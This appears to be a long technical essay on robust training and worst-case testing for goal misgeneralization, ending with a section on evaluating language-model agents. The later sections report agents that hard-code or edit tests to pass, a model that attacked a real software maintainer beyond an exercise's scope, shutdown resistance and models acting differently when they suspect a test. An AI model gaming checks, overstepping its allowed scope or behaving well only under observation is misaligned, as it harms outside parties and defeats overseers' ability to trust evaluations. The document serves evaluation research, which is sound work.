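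Liu and colleagues build the worst case into the reward. At each step, they find the group with the lowest expected reward for the current state and action, and use that group's arrivals. To avoid trying every group each time, they train a separate network to predict which one will be worst. Minimizing the worst group's training loss, as Group DRO does for classifiers, would not work well here. The usual loss in this kind of training measures how badly the agent predicts its future reward, and the group with the largest prediction error isn't necessarily the one with the lowest reward.

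They compared this method with several others in a small warehouse with 10 chutes, 20 destinations and nine groups.

| Training method | Share of packages that recirculate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.16% ± 2.35% |
| Random group at each step | 1.56% ± 1.45% |
| Predicted worst group at each step | 0.56% ± 0.18% |
| Worst group found by trying them all | 0.55% ± 0.13% |
| A separate policy for each group | 0.53% ± 0.14% |

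The comparison with random groups shows that variety alone brought only part of the improvement, and the separate policies indicate roughly the best result achievable in each group. However, the figures are averages over the groups. The small spread suggests that no group did much worse than the others, but a worst-group score would show directly how the worst group did.

In a larger simulation, with 187 chutes, 120 destinations and 21 groups drawn from four years of data, the robust policy cut the recirculation rate by an average of 80%. Ordinary training used data from only one of the four years, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training on the worst group from the benefit of seeing more groups. The test used new arrivals from the 21 training groups. Liu and colleagues also tried arrival patterns outside these groups and report that the policy still performed well.

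The method picks a new group at every step, so a simulated day can switch from one week's pattern to another's within minutes. This makes the training objective more pessimistic than any single group, much as the rectangular set was with the bridges. The test avoids this by using one group at a time.

In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) apply a similar method to the traffic lights at nine intersections, on a grid modelled on central Athens. They first trained a controller on evenly spread traffic. They then trained a second network to choose, every ten minutes, the blend of eight traffic patterns that would keep vehicles waiting longest under that controller. Finally, they trained the controller further on the blends this network chose. The table shows four of the nine patterns they tested.

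| Traffic pattern | Queued vehicles, before → after | Average speed in m/s, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern 7, from recorded Athens traffic | 105.2 → 32.9 | 4.9 → 8.7 |
| Pattern 6, synthetic | 60.1 → 39.9 | 4.7 → 8.3 |
| Pattern 5, synthetic | 64.6 → 51.3 | 5.6 → 6.5 |
| Pattern 8, Sioux Falls, not used in training | 65.7 → 38.4 | 6.8 → 8.4 |

The longest average queue fell by 51.2%, from 105.2 vehicles to 51.3, and the lowest average speed rose by 38.4%. With the extra training, pattern 5 went from having the second-shortest queue of the eight training patterns to having the longest. A tester who had retested only patterns 6 and 7 would have missed this new worst case. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the second network learned the original controller's weaknesses and did not adapt as the controller improved.

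Before the extra training, the controller had seen only one traffic pattern, and the results don't include a comparison with a controller trained equally on all eight. They therefore don't show how much of the gain came from concentrating on the worst cases. They also don't include an estimate of the shortest achievable queue in each pattern, so the queue of 51.3 vehicles in pattern 5 could be unavoidable.

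A mix of separate episodes never scores worse than the worst single pattern in it, but blending two patterns in the same streets creates a new pattern whose queues may be longer than those of either original. The tests covered the eight pure patterns but not the blends, so the worst score over the blends is unknown.

When the uncertainty set is a list of groups, a tester should state which groups it includes, whether the group can change during an episode, and whether groups can blend. The comparison agent should train on the same groups in equal proportions.

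### Sets built around a hidden common cause

A list of groups is practical when the tester can name them, but sometimes the tester knows only that two features usually occur together and might not always do so. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic both depend on the sun and human activity, which the car doesn't observe, and neither causes the other. A car that has learned to expect light traffic in the dark may fail on a busy night.

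Ding and colleagues use an uncertainty set that varies the distribution of the hidden cause but keeps the rules for how it affects everything else. This can produce a dark road with heavy traffic, which is a large change that still makes sense. Random noise on every measurement would mostly produce small or meaningless changes. They prove that in some tasks of $T$ steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, the best policy for the hidden-cause set beats the best policy for an ordinary rectangular set by at least $T/8$ in the worst case, whatever the size of the ordinary set.

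In practice, nobody observes the hidden cause, so the training method simulates a change in it. It takes a recorded state and replaces the value of one feature with the value from another state that differs greatly in that feature but is otherwise similar. For example, it might give a daytime scene the brightness of night. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on eight driving and robot-arm tasks in which a correlation from training no longer held. A score of 1 in the table matches ordinary training in the original environment. "Brightness" is the day-and-night driving task, and the averages cover all eight tasks.

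| Training method | Brightness | Average of eight tasks | Lowest of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Robust training with uniform noise | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Robust training with Gaussian noise | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Robust training with swapped features | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

Training against noise was meant to make the agents robust, but they did slightly worse on average than agents trained the ordinary way. Training with swapped features also didn't help against noise in one test. In a lifting task with strong added noise, the agent trained this way scored 0.44, about the same as the ordinary agent's 0.46. An agent can be robust to one kind of change and not to another, so a claim of robustness is of little use without a description of the uncertainty set.

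The method's swaps can break real causal links as well as misleading ones, and performance fell in both the original and the changed environments when more than 80% of the training data contained swaps. The tests covered only tasks whose inputs were short lists of measurements, not camera images. The hidden cause can also take a new distribution at every time step, so the set is still a product over time, and day could turn into night from one step to the next.

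A tester who uses this kind of set should name the features whose link it breaks, check that the new combinations are possible, and say whether the hidden cause stays fixed during an episode. In the mouse example, the designer's choice of where to put the cheese acts like a hidden cause because it makes "cheese" and "corner" go together in training, though neither causes the other.

### Near-optimal average return permits the wrong goal

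The methods above improve the worst return or reward, but they don't show that an agent will pursue the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems on this question, comparing ordinary training, which maximizes average return, with training that minimizes the highest regret.

For the first theorem, suppose that the returns on both goals lie between 0 and 1. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels is $C$-distinguishing, and all the others are non-distinguishing. After training, the agent meets a different mix, in which a larger share $\beta$ is $C$-distinguishing. Training stops at some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that training could accept,

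$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}}) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon,$$

that is optimal for the proxy goal in the new mix and does badly there on the intended goal:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{new}}) \;<\; \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{new}}) - \beta C.$$

The proof constructs such a policy. In each non-distinguishing level, the policy follows any proxy-optimal policy, which by definition is also optimal for the intended goal, so it loses nothing. In each distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than $C$. It can lose at most 1 in any level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, within the permitted margin. In the new mix, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of levels.

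Suppose 2% of training levels are distinguishing, but 90% of the levels the agent meets later are. Let the margin be 0.03 and $C$ be 0.8. The policy loses at most 0.02 in training, which is less than the margin, but more than $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ afterwards.

The theorem shows that training could accept this policy, but training may not find it. In CoinRun, for example, agents learned to go for the coin when only 2% of training levels had it in a random place. Since the policy loses more than $C$ in every distinguishing level, its average loss in training is more than $\alpha C$, here 0.016. Training that got within 0.016 of the best average return would therefore have to reject the policy, so either more training or more distinguishing levels would help.

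### Near-optimal worst-case regret does not permit it

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. A policy is near-optimal by this standard if its highest expected regret over all mixes of levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any policy can achieve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every such policy satisfies

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon$$

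for every mix $\Lambda$ of the levels, including mixes that consist entirely of distinguishing levels.

If the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy that is near-optimal for minimax regret therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix of levels. Conversely, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every mix is near-optimal for minimax regret. For a tester, this means that if an agent's true regret is at most 0.05 in every level, its average shortfall on any future mix of those levels is also at most 0.05.

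In the first theorem $\varepsilon$ bounds the average regret, and in the second it bounds the worst-case regret. A policy with an average regret of 0.02 can fail completely in 2% of levels, which a worst-case regret of 0.02 rules out. The second theorem therefore assumes much better training than the first, and it gives no method for achieving it. Experiments are needed to show whether real training can get close.

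Training also needs an adversary, a procedure that finds the levels where the current policy has the highest regret. If the adversary always finds a level where the policy's regret is within $\eta$ of the highest, the guarantee weakens only from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \eta$.

The guarantee can weaken much more when the agent doesn't see the whole level. The margin then grows by the difference between the unavoidable regret for the worst mix and that for the mix the agent actually meets. In the T-shaped maze example, the margin grows by 1 if the agent later meets only ordinary mazes, so the agent could fail every one and still meet the guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like the one Beukman and colleagues developed for this problem, which keeps reducing regret in other levels once the worst case can't improve further.

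### How rare can distinguishing levels be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarial training in their three mouse environments, with shares of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, plus 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training drew new random levels each round. The two adversarial methods kept a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trained the mouse on those. One, a form of prioritized level replay, could store only levels that the random generator had produced. The other, ACCEL, also made small random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits changed features such as the walls and the starting position but never moved the cheese away from the corner or the dish.

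| Environment | Share of distinguishing levels at which random sampling worked | Adversarial selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Worked at shares where random sampling failed |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | Worked at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL did worse than random sampling with estimated regret |

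ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three environments at every share above zero, including 0.001%. It worked because, once a distinguishing level was in the store, it could fill the store with slightly altered copies, so the mouse met such levels far more often than it would have by chance.

The estimate was misleading in Keys and Chests because it relied on the mouse's best return so far, which tends to be too low in levels with few chests. If the mouse has never earned more than 2.00 out of a possible 2.94 in such a level and now averages 1.90, the estimated regret is 0.10 instead of 1.04. A level with ten chests might have an estimated regret of 0.50 even if its true regret is below 1.04, so the adversary would keep the wrong level. This error affected ACCEL more than level replay, probably because ACCEL also made copies of the wrongly chosen levels.

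Longer training helped ordinary random sampling, as the first theorem would suggest. In Cheese on a Dish, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, mice gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, however, even 1,500 million steps of random sampling did not match what most of the adversarial methods achieved within 200 million. Adversarial training takes about twice as long per step because it has to evaluate extra levels, but this adds much less time than training for more than seven times as many steps.

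An adversary that selects from random levels can't help if the generator never produces a level that distinguishes the proxy goal from the intended one. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese anywhere, it prevented goal misgeneralization even if the generator always put the cheese in the corner. An important advantage over adding altered levels by hand is that nobody has to name the corner as the suspected proxy, but the result still depends on the designer allowing edits to the cheese's position.

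### What this training assumes

For the method to work, the designer must be able to train the agent in the levels the adversary finds where the proxy goal and the intended goal diverge, and must specify the correct reward in those levels.

A simulator or level generator usually meets the first condition for mazes. The condition is harder to meet for situations that nobody can simulate or that won't exist until people start using the agent. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, regret can't reveal the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention an alternative in which the agent recognizes that a situation is unfamiliar and asks an expert what to do.

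The second condition is easy to overlook because the reward seems obvious in ordinary levels. For example, a designer who trains an agent on mazes with a red line and a yellow gem has to decide which is the target. If the agent is rewarded for reaching the gem when the designer would have wanted the line, an adversary that looks for high regret will find those mazes and train the agent firmly on the wrong goal. A test that used the same reward function would then give the agent a good score. It therefore makes sense to have a person review the reward in the levels the adversary selects most often.

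### Why a training variant is no longer a clean test

Group DRO shows how misleading a worst score can be when it comes from training data. The method chooses the network's weights $w$ to minimize the largest group loss on the training set:

$$\min_{w} \max_{g} \hat L_g(w).$$

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks this way under the same three conditions as their ordinary networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the training images and on new images from the same groups.

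| Version of Group DRO | Waterbirds, training → test | CelebA, training → test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to a perfect fit | 100.0% → 76.9% | 100.0% → 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 97.5% → 84.6% | 93.4% → 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 74.2% → 86.0% | 85.1% → 88.3% |

The three versions rank in opposite orders on training and test scores. On CelebA, the network with a perfect worst-group score in training correctly classified fewer than half of the blond men in the test set, the same share as a network trained for average accuracy. Once a network classifies every training image correctly with losses close to zero, all groups have almost the same loss, so a worst-group method has nothing left to improve.

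Accuracy drops most between training and test in small groups. On Waterbirds, with the strong weight penalty, it dropped by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. It makes training focus more on the groups whose training scores are least reliable, but checking whether this worked requires testing on new images.

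An agent trained repeatedly on a small set of bad levels can memorize them and still fail on others. One of the simulated humanoids learned to handle every starting pose that had made it fall, yet still fell from others. New levels from the same variant would expose this, but they wouldn't expose an agent that has learned a general rule that is too narrow, such as "look for the cheese near the corner as well as in it".

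Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They trained mice with the distinguishing levels restricted to a square region around the corner, then tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Random sampling did poorly at every region size. The adversarial methods did better in some cases but not all. In their main experiments, the test levels came from the same generator as the distinguishing levels in training, except when training included no distinguishing levels. Those results show that the mice could handle new mazes of a kind they had practised on, but not that training on one variant had prepared them for another.

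### Holding out levels and whole variants

A tester can separate these explanations by holding out some levels of each training variant, along with some entire variants. The invented scores below show how to read the results, assuming the variants are equally difficult.

| Levels used in training | New levels, same variants | Variants not used in training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | What the agent learned carries over to these new variants |
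| 99% | 61% | 58% | The agent memorized its training levels |
| 99% | 97% | 40% | The agent handles the variants it practised but not others |
| 62% | 61% | 60% | Training hasn't solved the original variants |

If the agent does badly on variants it has never seen, the tester should check its proxy return and its results on matched levels before concluding that it has the wrong goal.

1. Choose the held-out levels and variants before training starts, and make sure that the adversary and its edits can't produce them. An edit that moves the cheese anywhere would use up a variant reserved for testing.
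2. Hold out whole wall layouts, not just cheese positions. Two mazes that differ by one square are technically different levels, but an agent may treat them as the same.
3. Hold out a variant at the edge of the range, such as the farthest cheese positions. If near and far positions are both in training, doing well at middle distances is weak evidence of anything broader.
4. Hold out at least one suspected proxy. If training separates the cheese from the corner, for example, keep the levels that separate the cheese from the dish for the test.
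5. Use a separate set of variants to choose training settings or decide when to stop.
6. Search again for bad variants after training, because the worst one may have changed, as it did with the traffic lights.
7. Treat a variant as part of the training set as soon as its score has led anyone to change the training, even if the agent never practised on it.

The fifth rule matters because choosing the best agent by its test score inflates that score. Suppose a developer trains ten agents that would each solve 80% of a variant's levels, tests each on 100 levels and keeps the best. That agent will score about 86% on average, purely by luck. Picking the lowest of many variant scores makes an agent look worse than it is, so the two errors can partly cancel, and nobody could tell from the result by how much.

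A held-out variant also needs to be difficult enough to be informative. The Sioux Falls traffic pattern was a proper held-out variant, and the robust controller shortened queues there by 41.6%. But the original controller already had shorter queues there than in six of the eight training patterns, so the result provides little evidence of how the robust controller would handle a difficult pattern.

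The agent can't learn from variants kept for testing, which may be a significant loss if there are only a few variants. One solution is to leave out each variant in turn, train on the rest, and test on the one left out. With five variants and ten training runs for each, this takes 50 runs. The lowest of the five scores estimates how badly the training method might do on a variant that isn't among the five.

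The developer can then train a final agent on all five variants. The earlier scores evaluate the training method but not this agent, which may have learned a different proxy than the earlier agents did. The tester can still measure it on new levels of the five variants, but would need a sixth variant to test it on one it hasn't trained on.

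## Applying the method to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools, for example to read files, run commands and send messages. Its environment consists of the instructions it receives, the files it can open, the tools it can call and the messages that come back. A level is one complete set of these. To make a variant, the tester changes one fact in the scenario and keeps the task the same.

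For example, *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) varies what happens when an agent tries to use a tool it shouldn't. The environment blocks the attempt, allows it after a strong warning, or gives only a mild warning.

A carefully written scenario can lead a language model into many kinds of bad behaviour, so it helps to change one fact in the scenario at a time. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that resists shutdown. The model may have a general tendency to protect itself, or the scenario may be so leading that the model would have resisted anything. If the model resists just as often when nothing threatens it, self-protection is a poor explanation.

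Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so each variant needs repeated runs.

### A working program or passing tests

Suppose a user asks an agent to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers, and gives it tests to run as it works. The intended goal is to write a function that works for every list, while the proxy goal is to pass the supplied tests. The tester keeps a second set of tests, hidden from the agent, based on the user's description.

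| Variant | What the two goals call for | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The file generates new, correct tests of every kind at each run | The same program | Both test scores, as a check of skill |
| The tests are correct but leave out lists of even length | A working program passes, but so does one that fails on even lengths | The hidden-test score on even lengths |
| One test demands a wrong answer | Different programs | Which tests pass, and whether the agent reports the faulty one |
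| One test demands a wrong answer, and the agent can edit the file | Different programs | The same, plus any edits to the tests |
| One test demands a wrong answer, and the agent can stop and ask for help | Different programs | The same, plus whether it stops |
| All the tests are correct, and the agent can stop and ask for help | The same program | How often it stops needlessly |

The first variant needs new tests at each run because a program could pass any fixed set by storing the answers. In the second variant, a good hidden-test score is only weak evidence about the agent's goal, since an agent that cares only about the visible tests might still write a working program. In the variant with the faulty test, the agent must choose between passing that test and writing a correct function. If it writes a correct function, it fails the faulty test but can still get a perfect hidden-test score.

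The user's instructions have to make clear that the description takes priority over the tests. Otherwise, an agent that changes the function to pass the faulty test may have made a reasonable guess about what the user wanted.

### Coding results by variant

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) built the faulty-test variant on a large scale. It used tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, where an agent repairs bugs in real software projects. A language model altered the tests to contradict the task description, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a copy of a test with a different expected answer. An agent can pass the altered tests only by violating the description, so its pass rate is how often it cheats, and the ideal score is 0%.

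When one answer was changed, the 2025 model GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. When the tests contradicted each other, it cheated on 54% and 1%, respectively. The mean of these four rates is about 33%, less than half the worst rate of 76%.

Zhong and colleagues also changed other facts about the scenario while keeping the contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate, before → after |
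|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% → 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% → 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% → 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% → 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% → 12% |
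| One submission instead of several | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% → 33% |

The strict instructions told the agent to stop and point out any faulty test. On the unaltered LiveCodeBench tasks, the models' scores didn't differ significantly between instructions, so a difference in skill doesn't explain the drop from 92% to 1%. Ambiguity in the loosest instructions doesn't fully explain it either. They asked the agent to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which was impossible. A second version left out the request to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time.

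Some changes affect more than the agent's opportunity to cheat. Hiding the tests brought cheating on SWE-bench close to zero but lowered scores on the original tasks, because the agent lost useful information. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests. Agents could still write code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer.

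In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied visible tests that are correct but incomplete. Their 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests check them in combination. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The largest drop from visible to hidden score in any run was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution has under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it has over 25,000.

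Zhao and colleagues treat the whole drop as a sign that the agent gamed the tests. One agent clearly did this by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. In other runs, the agent may have lacked the skill to make the features work together. Weaker models had larger drops, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as it fits gaming. A tester could tell the two apart by showing the agent some of the combined tests and scoring it on others, since an agent that still does badly probably lacks the skill.

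### Replays of the AISI incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and the usual safeguards against misuse were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to compromise a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. The model had described the maintainer as simulated.

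The model may have attacked only because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. To test this, AISI replayed the case with that fact changed. AISI (2026) summarized the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

When a long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the harmful step and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. A simulator with no internet access produced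 the responses to the model's actions. The researchers also asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether continuing was within the scope of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, the model began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But its behaviour didn't change, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. The 95% Wilson intervals for the attack rate are 87% to 100% without the ban and 4% to 30% with it.

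The mistaken-identity explanation looks weak because correcting the mistake changed what the model said about the attack but not whether it attacked. The explicit ban had a large effect but didn't work every time. A tester who had only asked the model questions would have missed the problem.

The replays don't show how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack, because each began at a point in the most serious run just before a harmful step. The researchers also counted preparing an attack in a replay as continuing it. The 9 in 43 figure is closer to a rate for that exercise, though it includes less serious actions.

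Most of the other models tested had a similar gap between answers and behaviour. Six of seven frequently continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them. The wording of a question can therefore change the result, which is another reason to score what an agent does.

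### When the best achievable score is unknown

Calculating regret requires the best achievable score in each variant, and a shortest-path program cannot compute that score for an open-ended task. Coding benchmarks avoid this problem in two ways. Zhao and colleagues supply a reference solution for each task that passes both sets of tests, so a perfect score is always possible. Zhong and colleagues make honest success impossible, so the ideal cheating rate is always 0%. Zhong's group checked the altered SWE-bench tasks by running the original correct fix and the unrepaired program, and discarded any task whose tests either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests.

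The ideal rate of harmful behaviour is also 0%, but an agent can reach it for the wrong reason. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) turned the AISI incident into a simulated test with 100 scenarios. In most of them, the agent takes over a difficult security exercise after many failed attempts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran eight models on these scenarios and recorded how often each reached the final stage of an attack on an outside party. When a model held back, they looked for the main reason in its written reasoning.

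| Model | Reached the final stage | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

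GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 tie at 0%, but GPT-5.5 might do worse in a variant with fewer obstacles. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low. An easier variant would help, as it did with the simplified Atari games. The tester should also give credit for reporting that the exercise can't be solved within its rules, since that may be the best possible result.

In some scenarios, the ideal behaviour is unclear. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues counted it as a failure when an assistant didn't send an urgent email its user had requested. Several Claude models failed to send it almost only when their stated goals conflicted with the user's. But they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be reasonable when goals conflict. Someone has to read a sample of the transcripts before treating this kind of score as evidence of a wrong goal.

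### Choosing variants without a natural list

Waterbirds has four groups, but a text scenario has no obvious list of facts to vary. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues chose 12 facts, including whether the agent has a stated goal, whether anyone threatens to replace it, whether a person will review its actions, and what the date is. They built these into 11 environments, with a few exceptions, and tested 23 models. Each fact has two to eight possible values, which gives about 7.4 million combinations per environment. The study's 628,653 runs average about 2,500 per model in each environment.

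They therefore drew the values at random and estimated the effect of each fact separately. If $F_i$ is the value of fact $i$, the model for the probability of bad behaviour is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-b - c_1(F_1) - \dots - c_{12}(F_{12})\bigr)},$$

where $b$ sets the baseline and $c_i$ is the fitted effect of fact $i$. Effects add up on this scale, which means that they multiply the odds, $P/(1-P)$. Doubling the odds takes a rate of 1% to about 2%, or 33% to 50%. If three facts each double the odds and the baseline rate is 5%, the predicted rate with all three is about 30%.

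A tester could use this to predict the worst combination without running it, by choosing the worst value of each fact. The prediction assumes that each fact has the same effect whatever the others are. It would miss an agent that misbehaves only when, say, it has a conflicting goal and nobody is watching, so the tester should run both the predicted worst combinations and some random ones.

The facts with the largest effects were stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misbehaviour, and instructions about acting independently. Stated goals and goal conflicts increased bad behaviour in 92% of the cases where they had a significant effect, which suggests that they are good facts to vary first.

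Bad behaviour was so rare at first that the researchers had to rewrite the environments to produce it. This can bias the comparison. If a tester rewrites a threatening scenario until the agent misbehaves and then removes the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect. To reduce this bias, the researchers judged each rewrite on random combinations of facts and randomly chosen models.

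Souly and colleagues had a language model write their 100 scenarios, and they acknowledge that other kinds of scenario may produce similar behaviour. They also added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the 10 scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Each scenario had only about five runs, too few to tell much about any single one.

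In the same 10 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs and always received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated the message as permission in 44% of runs. A tester could add another variant that replaces the message with a clear refusal and see whether the agent obeys it.

### Groups formed during training

The training process can also form the groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. The model tries each problem eight times, and the program keeps a running record of how often at least one attempt succeeds. The program sorts the problems into groups by success rate, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and moves problems between groups as the model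 improves.

Training then gives more weight to groups with a high recent loss. If $S_b$ is the running average loss in group $b$, limited to a fixed range, the weight is

$$\omega_b = \exp(\eta S_b),$$

where $\eta$ controls how strongly training favours the worst groups. With this weighting, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 63.7% of test problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 56.3% after ordinary training. In a smaller experiment on a benchmark called MATH, accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

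These groups sort problems by difficulty and don't show where the proxy goal and the intended goal diverge. The program checks only whether the final answer is right, so a problem solved with a faulty shortcut goes into the same group as one solved properly. If the shortcut works on every training problem, the groups won't expose it, as in CoinRun before the coin was moved. If the shortcut fails on a few problems, those go into a low-success group along with problems that are simply hard. A tester could search that group for a pattern, but the grouping doesn't identify one.

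Fixed groups may not separate the proxy goal from the intended goal. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) groups training data by source and notes that the worst source changes as the model learns. This grouping separates the two goals only if some source happens to contain examples where they diverge.

### Variants that look like tests

A change to a scenario can also make it look more like a test. If the agent then behaves differently, the tester can't tell whether it responded to the changed fact or to signs of being tested. In the experiments by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, several of the 12 facts affected how often Claude 4.5 models mentioned that they might be in a test. For example, a goal conflict changed the odds of such a mention by up to a factor of two.

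An agent that recognizes a test of its conduct may behave better than usual, while one that takes its targets to be simulated may behave worse because the harm seems unreal. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real targets. However, some of the evidence it gave was false. In one case it miscounted a 64-character string as having 63 characters and concluded that the string was fake. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

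The attack rates for the newer Anthropic models may be too low. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models attacked far less but raised this possibility much more often, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

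*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the problem formally. Suppose two agents behave identically whenever they detect signs of a test, but only one behaves well otherwise. If every variant contains such signs, both agents get the same worst-variant score, and adding more such variants won't distinguish them. This applies whether an agent responds to the signs by accident or to serve some other goal.

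One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues gave their simulator tools for details it often got wrong, and let it go back and correct mistakes that the agent had noticed. Another is to identify the features that reveal a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) runs test scenarios and tasks from real use through two software set-ups, then measures how well models can tell the scenarios from the real tasks. If real tasks also look like tests in one of the set-ups, its software is probably the cause. If only the test scenarios do, they need rewriting.

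Counting how often an agent mentions a test isn't enough to show how often it recognizes one. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one in 45% of cases. A more direct method is to alter the model's internal activity. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that almost never misbehaved in tests but often recognized them. When researchers suppressed the activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more.
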